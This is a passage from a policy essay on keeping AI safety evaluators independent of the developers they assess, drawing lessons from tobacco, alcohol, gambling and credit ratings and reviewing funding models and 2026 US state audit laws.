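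Their better argument rests on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify waiting before banning something, but it is a poor reason to delay a rule that mainly produces evidence.

Casper and colleagues also criticized a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had company ties. A later article by many of the same people, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), said that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, so the two sides' views are now fairly close.

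Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on California's report on frontier AI, which draws on the history of tobacco. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders need to check what a company says about risks it understands better than anyone else, though they say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Their other example is ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

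The comparison works better for tactics than for products. ASH, a British tobacco-control charity, points this out for social media in *why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, noting that the politician Wes Streeting had compared the two industries' tactics. Companies can lobby in the same way for a cigarette and for a useful tool. According to TUN's news item *Study*, researchers at four universities listed 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about AI policy and likened them to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. But news coverage is a skewed sample, because journalists have little reason to write about a company that lobbied harmlessly.

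### Money and access

Tobacco companies punished universities by withdrawing money. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

Technology companies can also withdraw data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many social media researchers relied on, and that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Facebook ordered a New York University project to stop collecting data on its advertising and disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021.

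AI evaluators are in a weaker position than those researchers, who could at least copy public posts, because an unreleased model can't be copied from a website. A developer would embarrass itself by dismissing a well-known evaluator after a bad review, which gives that evaluator some protection, but a small, little-known group has much less.

### What researchers study

Companies can shape a field by supporting researchers whose interests already suit them, as the cigarette makers did when they chose a geneticist to direct their research. Those researchers then publish more, win promotion and train students. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection.

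There is decent evidence of something like it in social media research, where two of the companies involved, Google and Meta, also build frontier AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from a social media company. Such a tie was apparent from only 20% of the articles.

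Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Critics have long made a similar complaint about gambling, that industry money goes to studies of gamblers instead of slot machines. The findings don't show whether company support changed anyone's research interests or went to people who already had those interests. The most common tie was past collaboration with company staff, not funding. Either way, the imbalance could matter to policy, because articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention.

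Company-funded AI papers get more attention too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. By one measure, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with no funding. This may be because companies pick good researchers, and we can't tell from citation counts whether a finding is wrong or which questions researchers didn't ask.

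*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test for AI safety. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to bias. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as medical advice, persuasion or misinformation.

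But the universities' share was only 6%. If these percentages apply to the raw totals, they amount to about 15 of 383 company papers and 48 of 795 university papers, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, in which companies describe a new model's risks, so they may have missed relevant company work. A shortage of data probably explains much of the neglect, since university researchers can't see millions of private conversations. Independent gambling researchers are similarly short of data on slot machines.

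This drift is a bigger problem for some harms than others. A company that studies alignment and ignores compulsive use is neglecting its customers, but people worried about catastrophe want it to study alignment. For them, the worrying drift would be within alignment research, towards methods that make a model more pleasant to use and away from finding evidence that it should not be released. Strauss and colleagues' categories are too broad to detect that shift.

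### Voluntary bodies and laws

On 29 September 2026 the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards, with legislation left for later. The American distillers' campaign on drinking in pregnancy also took the place of a rule, and the law requiring warning labels came years later. Nobody knows whether Congress would have acted on AI without the accord, so the resemblance justifies little more than suspicion.

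Europe is a partial counterexample, because voluntary promises didn't replace legislation there. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, though such promises may have softened it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' warnings of extinction in September 2023, praised America's voluntary rules and later pushed to weaken the act.

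The law that a voluntary body displaces might have been a bad one, and delaying a bad law does less harm than delaying a good one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies are especially likely to capture regulators where technology changes quickly and the companies hold most of the information, as in AI. Tobacco companies, for example, lobbied against stronger wording for the first American cigarette warning, which in 1966 said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues add that weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

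AI evaluators could even make laws more likely. Legislators could require a reliable test for dangerous abilities, whereas a leaflet about sensible drinking doesn't help a government set a minimum price for alcohol. Independent risk assessment is one of the fifteen process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, but somebody has to know how to do it before a law can require it. Evaluators make laws more likely only if they publish methods that a regulator could use without the developers' help.

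### Who profits from the harm

Alcohol companies would lose a large part of their revenue if everyone followed the drinking guidelines. AI companies have no similar interest in catastrophe. Their staff and shareholders would suffer along with everyone else, and even a smaller disaster could bring lawsuits or a ban. This is the biggest difference between the two industries, and it makes the nuclear industry a better comparison for AI than the alcohol industry.

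A shared danger still doesn't give companies enough reason to be careful. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs a company $2 billion in sales and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion, the delay reduces the company's expected loss by only $1 billion, so it releases the model without delay. If the catastrophe would also cost the world $100 trillion, the delay would reduce the world's expected loss by $100 billion.

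Competition makes this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that, in its model, raising every company's safety share to 25% cuts the risk only from 75.0% to 53.6% if the companies keep racing, because they also move faster. Adding a common rule on how much research each company does cuts it to 4.1%. If audits instead make safety research more productive, the companies speed up and lose 26–34% of the benefit. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how an honest evaluator could improve every company's safety work and still leave most of the risk in place.

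For everyday harms, AI companies' interests can look much more like a casino's. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits that accuse Character.ai of designing its character-playing chatbots to be addictive. A company that earns money from advertising or charges by the message gains when a lonely teenager can't stop typing. One that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on that customer because it pays for the computing power behind each reply, though it still wants the subscription renewed. Studies have measured how much gambling revenue comes from people with gambling problems. No similar study of AI seems to exist yet, though companies have the records to produce one.

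### Testing products instead of advising users

Drinkaware tells people to drink less, while METR and Apollo Research test what AI models can do. We can therefore learn little about AI evaluators from the weak results of slogans and leaflets, because evaluators' work is closer to crash testing. Urging people to be careful would also be useless against a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can reduce their own risk by wearing seat belts or quitting smoking, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

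Advice to users could still distract from everyday harms. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false posts, according to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues. Some of these prompts may help, but they do not change the platform's design.

Testing also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bad result. According to the same article, Meta's researchers accepted a loose standard of proof (p below 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. In a study of the 2020 American election by Meta and academics, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for having tested many outcomes, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but the corrected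 result would still have counted as an effect under the looser standard. An AI developer that sets its own danger thresholds can similarly choose what counts as a bad result, even if an outsider runs the test.

### Knowledge inside the companies

Tobacco-control groups could refuse to deal with cigarette makers and still prove that smoking kills, because doctors could study patients and death certificates. AI researchers who refused all contact with developers would lose much of their evidence. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued the companies' data on how people use AI, though they worried about the neutrality of company research.

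Abdalla and Abdalla want anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent, but concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues also reject a complete separation between researchers and industry. The tobacco lesson of keeping the industry out therefore applies much better to funding than to access. To get information about an unreleased model, evaluators need either the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

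### Companies that call their own product dangerous

In 1954 the cigarette makers said their product was not injurious to health, whereas in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hiscott accepts that this difference limits the comparison but offers a cynical explanation for it, that executives who stress the danger can present themselves as the only people able to manage it. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar argument, and thinks the executives more likely saw the advantage individually than planned it together.

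The companies' positions on legislation are better evidence than their warnings. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic cautiously supported the amended version. No cigarette maker of the 1950s did anything comparable. Still, disclosure rules add little burden for a company that already publishes much of the material, so support for a law that could stop a profitable release would be more convincing.

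Alcohol is a more useful comparison than tobacco. Brewers have long agreed that drinking can kill, and they funded bodies that said so, while opposing higher prices. A developer can likewise be sincere about the dangers of AI in general and still be too optimistic about the model it wants to sell next month. General warnings don't help evaluators much, because they have to judge that particular model.

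### What ten quiet years can show

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to explain why a good safety record can mislead. Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights would have been 39%.

AI catastrophes would be even harder to learn from. If a safety body halves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of a decade without one rises only from 90% to 95%. Someone who began with even odds that the body works should therefore be only 51% confident after such a decade. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. If one did happen during the first decade, confidence should fall to about 34%, which wouldn't prove that the body was useless.

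The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. This is optimistic, because models change so quickly that a safe year with one model is only weak evidence about the safety of the next.

Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because there are more of them. Suppose one serious near miss in a hundred becomes a catastrophe. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe then implies about ten near misses a decade, and a body that halves the risk by preventing near misses would reduce that to about five. If investigators counted five, someone who initially thought the body was as likely to work as not should be about 82% confident that it works. This depends on companies reporting near misses honestly, and on the body preventing the dangerous kinds and not just those that are easy to prevent.

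Evaluators could also test themselves by asking a developer to plant 50 faults in a model or its safeguards without telling them where. If they found 40, their true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 67% and 89%. This one exercise would reveal more about their competence than decades without a disaster. It wouldn't show how well they find faults that nobody has thought of, or whether the company fixes the ones they report. To judge whether the company fixes them, outsiders need to know which warnings led to a repair, a delay or a cancelled release.

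### Everyday harms

Most of the lessons from gambling and alcohol carry over to everyday AI harms such as fraud, bad medical advice and compulsive use. AI companies may profit from the behaviour that does the damage, and they control the data. They could also easily support research on careless users instead of on product design. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and technical researchers already pay too little attention to addiction and the loss of skills from relying on AI.

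These harms are also common enough that a large fall would stand out from chance, as it would with a whole country's drink-driving crashes. Companies could introduce a safeguard for randomly chosen users and compare their outcomes with other users', as gambling companies could have done with spending limits. If an industry-funded body works on these problems for several years and can report only guidelines and training sessions, it deserves the same scepticism as the alcohol bodies.

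### Catastrophic harms

The record of alcohol and gambling is a weaker guide to catastrophic risks from AI. A catastrophe would hurt developers too, so their support for safety research is more believable than a brewer's support for moderation. Demanding proof of reduced harm would also be unreasonable, because nobody could supply it before it was too late.

The lessons about access and delay carry over to AI, and the stakes make them more important. Competition can push a developer to release a model it would prefer to hold back, and the evaluator best placed to object needs that developer's permission to examine it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose funders also feared a shared disaster, worked alongside a regulator that could shut a reactor down. Without such a regulator, an AI evaluator can find the danger but has to rely on the developer to stop.

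## Ways to separate who pays from who judges in AI

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Other industries have tried several ways to prevent this, and advocates of independent AI evaluation are now copying those methods. Illinois has gone furthest in law by requiring yearly audits of the largest developers, but each developer still hires its own auditor.

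### What went wrong with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued securities backed by bundles of mortgages paid credit-rating agencies to grade how safe the securities were. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another that would give it. Investors relied on top grades for securities backed by risky mortgages, and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. Another cause of the losses was that the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could also have made.

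Letting developers shop for evaluators makes unsafe products more likely to pass, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe product by mistake. All three would reject it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a developer free to try them all would get at least one pass 49% of the time. If someone else assigned a single evaluator, the product would pass only 20% of the time.

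Shopping for evaluators also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all products are unsafe, and each evaluator passes a safe product 90% of the time. The share of passing products that are unsafe rises from 18% with one assigned evaluator to 33% when companies can shop around.

Real evaluators often share methods, so their mistakes overlap and a second opinion helps the developer less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If all three evaluators always made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by shopping around. But evaluators who want repeat business may also become more lenient. If that raised each one's error rate from 20% to 30%, and their mistakes were independent, a developer who shopped around would succeed 66% of the time.

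Nobody has shown that an AI developer hid a bad evaluation and paid for a better one, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluator is.

### Disclosure and conflict rules

The cheapest remedy is to let developers keep paying their evaluators but set rules for the relationship. In December 2025 METR, Transluce and six other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard is AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time for a thorough evaluation, and leaves them in control of their methods and how they present the results. Payment cannot depend on those results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts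 of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. People should not work on an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is more lenient about shares. It would bar only lead auditors from holding them directly, and would let the rest of the team keep theirs if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues argue that so many experts own shares in AI companies that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies also can't easily sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on one narrow technical task. This is a reasonable compromise in a small field, but that task could be the test that decides the audit's result.

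They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client and to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. Either limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 17% of its revenue from each. To bring each down to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its revenue elsewhere.

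FAR.AI, a safety research organization, holds itself to a stricter rule, capping its combined revenue from all for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total (*We are committed to transparency*). Such caps limit fees but not other ties. Accenture would easily meet a 10% limit on income from Anthropic, yet it has other commercial reasons to want Claude to do well.

Conflict-of-interest rules cost little and exclude the worst conflicts, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next year. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so it does not settle who will control the computing power and model access needed for the next one. Miles Brundage, who helped found one of the Forum's member organizations, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*).

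Publishing a list of evaluations would do more to discourage developers from shopping for favorable evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. If developers also had to register every evaluation before it began, readers would see any failures as well as the passes. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason.

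### Refusing developers' money

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no cash from developers. Brundage's launch announcement does not state such a rule, but its list of donors is consistent with one. The list includes foundations, individuals and an AI insurance company but no frontier developer, and no donor supplies most of the money.

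AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, except executives. METR refuses such donations. An employee who donates to an auditing institute probably wants tougher audits, but may also own shares that would lose value after a tough audit.

When an evaluator refuses developers' money, the developers lose their most obvious way to punish it, but they still control access, and the evaluator comes to depend on philanthropists. This approach may also be too expensive on a large scale. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). That budget is about $460,000 per person per year, and AVERI is a think tank that doesn't plan to carry out routine audits. Donors would have to pay for many more people if every frontier developer needed a thorough audit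 every year.

### Trusts and voluntary pools

A company can also make its funding irreversible. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against decisions to remove or keep content. Kalkar and colleagues describe an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and Meta can't end one without the consent of separate trustees who serve fixed terms. So Meta can't cut the budget partway through or dismiss a member over a ruling it dislikes.

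But the money runs out, and only Meta tops it up, most recently in May 2026. As a renewal approaches, the board has a reason to avoid upsetting Meta, as any charity with a single donor would. A larger gift could remove that reason. A trust that invested its money and spent 4% of it a year would need about $550 million to provide $22 million a year indefinitely. If the $1 billion that Anthropic is expected to invest in its partnership with Accenture over five years went into such a trust instead, it could fund about $40 million of evaluation a year indefinitely. That is a fifth of the partnership's yearly amount, but Anthropic could not threaten to withhold it.

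Several developers could pay into one fund instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund, for which the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and supply the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any single developer, but they would still depend on developers as a group, because the Forum belongs to the developers and any company could stop contributing. Britain's gambling companies also pooled their donations, and the charity that received them still had to worry about its largest donors.

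Neither a trust nor a voluntary pool gives evaluators any right of access, so a developer could fund evaluation generously and still refuse to hand over a model.

### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete separation. Their plan covers independent verification organizations, evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a single fund, scaled to how much evaluation work their systems require. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it.

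Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several evaluators were good enough, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick the replacement. The evaluator would receive its fee as it completed each stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

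In the worked example, this plan would bring the chance of passing an unsafe product back down from 49% to 20%. Because it would not make the evaluators more accurate, the plan also includes a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. If two independent evaluators both had to pass a product, an unsafe one would get through only 4% of the time. But safe products would pass 81% of the time instead of 90%, so developers would have to dispute more false alarms.

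Pollution auditing provides good evidence that this kind of reform can work. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure reliably than whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

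The American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Public companies and stockbroking firms must pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, oversees it. The fees fund the board's inspections of auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for legally requiring an industry to fund its overseer, but not for assigning auditors to companies.

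Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Under Britain's gambling levy, companies likewise don't decide how much they pay or who receives the money. Kalkar and colleagues also borrow ideas from the Health Effects Institute and the International Accord, but these are less close precedents because carmakers and clothing brands chose to join them.

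The fees can be small relative to developers' revenue. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough to fund more than 100 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per person. Setting up the institutions is harder, because most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet. The four people who wrote the plan may also have an interest in it, because all of them are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could benefit if the market grew.

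Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, but they think payment by insurers deserves attention because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Crash tests paid for by motor insurers have worked well for that reason. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost a thousand times more. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to developers paying, but so far that progress consists mostly of proposals.

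### The law at the end of 2026

American states have passed several laws on AI evaluators, and Congress has two proposals. The table draws mainly on an autumn 2026 survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Evaluation of AI companies | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Compulsory every year for large frontier developers, from 2028 | No agency named |
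| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Compulsory twice a year for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

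#### Illinois

The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws for frontier developers but do not require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

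In Illinois, the developer both chooses and pays its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. This is roughly the protection that AEF-1 gives, but with the force of law. It stops a developer from paying for a favorable result, but a developer that dislikes one year's audit can apparently hire a different auditor the next year.

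The law is stronger on access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

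The audit also has a narrow purpose. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a check on whether the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak one. Outside certification had the same weakness in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

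#### California, Connecticut and Congress

California has done nearly the opposite of Illinois. Under SB 813, organizations can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use a designated organization. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Connecticut's pilot allows the state to approve up to five evaluators, who will assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer a lenient evaluator. If the five evaluators were like those in the worked example, a company that could try them all would find at least one that passed its unsafe product 67% of the time.

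The survey by Kalkar and colleagues lists who would license evaluators under the two federal proposals, but it lists no rule on who would choose or pay the evaluators. Both proposals would require assessments more often than Illinois does. The discussion draft would also override some state laws on AI and protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would help an evaluator whose honest report angers a rich developer, but it would also prevent people from suing a careless evaluator whose mistakes had hurt them.

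Illinois requires audits without licensing auditors, and California designates evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. A state that combined the two laws would have most of what the compulsory plan needs. It would still have to collect the fees itself and stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

### Objections to taking the choice away from developers

A fund that assigns evaluators would have few to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI outside the developers. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, METR had between 21 and 50, and the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Kahn notes that developers often hire away the few people with the right skills. If only two groups can test properly for deception, an administrator will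 end up assigning the ones that the developer would probably have hired anyway. Part of the fund could pay to train more people, but this would take years, and the Illinois audits start in just over a year. Requiring audits before there are enough good auditors could encourage firms to mass-produce cheap, superficial audits.

Security is a more serious objection to rotating evaluators than to pooling the money. Each new evaluator adds people who know how a developer's most valuable and dangerous systems work. The risk is greatest with embedded assessments, where outsiders see the most. Kalkar and colleagues suggest background checks, controlled rooms for reading documents, and loss of designation for anyone who mishandles secrets. An administrator could also assign an evaluator to a developer for several years instead of choosing a new one for every model. Fewer people would then have access,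 but evaluators and the developer's staff would have more time to become friends.

Public rules may also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so about six could appear between yearly audits. If each model required competitive bidding, it might be out of date before the bidding finished. Appointing evaluators in advance would help, as would having audit results expire when the system changes significantly. The objection about speed applies at least as strongly to the Illinois law, under which developers choose their own auditors.

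If companies don't choose their own evaluators, somebody else must, and politicians or the industry might capture whoever does. A government could assign the harshest evaluators to a company it disliked, or cut the fund's budget to help a national champion. Britain gave oversight of its gambling levy to the ministry that also wants the industry to grow. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because it had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB, its regulator, planned to inspect. Some of that information came from former PCAOB staff it had hired.

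Kalkar and colleagues point out that the body that designates evaluators could be outside the government, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. That would reduce the political risk but leave open the question of who appoints its directors. Companies could also try to influence what evaluators test for. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. With a threshold that high, even a fully independent evaluator could rarely stop a release.

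For existing evaluators, the most important objection is that they could lose access. METR's staff can now see much of what Anthropic's own risk team sees because Anthropic decided to let them. If a law made evaluation compulsory and assigned an evaluator the developer didn't know, the developer might hand the whole process to its lawyers and provide only what the law required, so evaluators could learn less despite being more independent.

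This is a good reason for the law to require access as well as payment. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputes over documents, and want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors assume the worst when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. A developer could still invite METR in on more generous terms, as long as this did not replace the compulsory evaluation.
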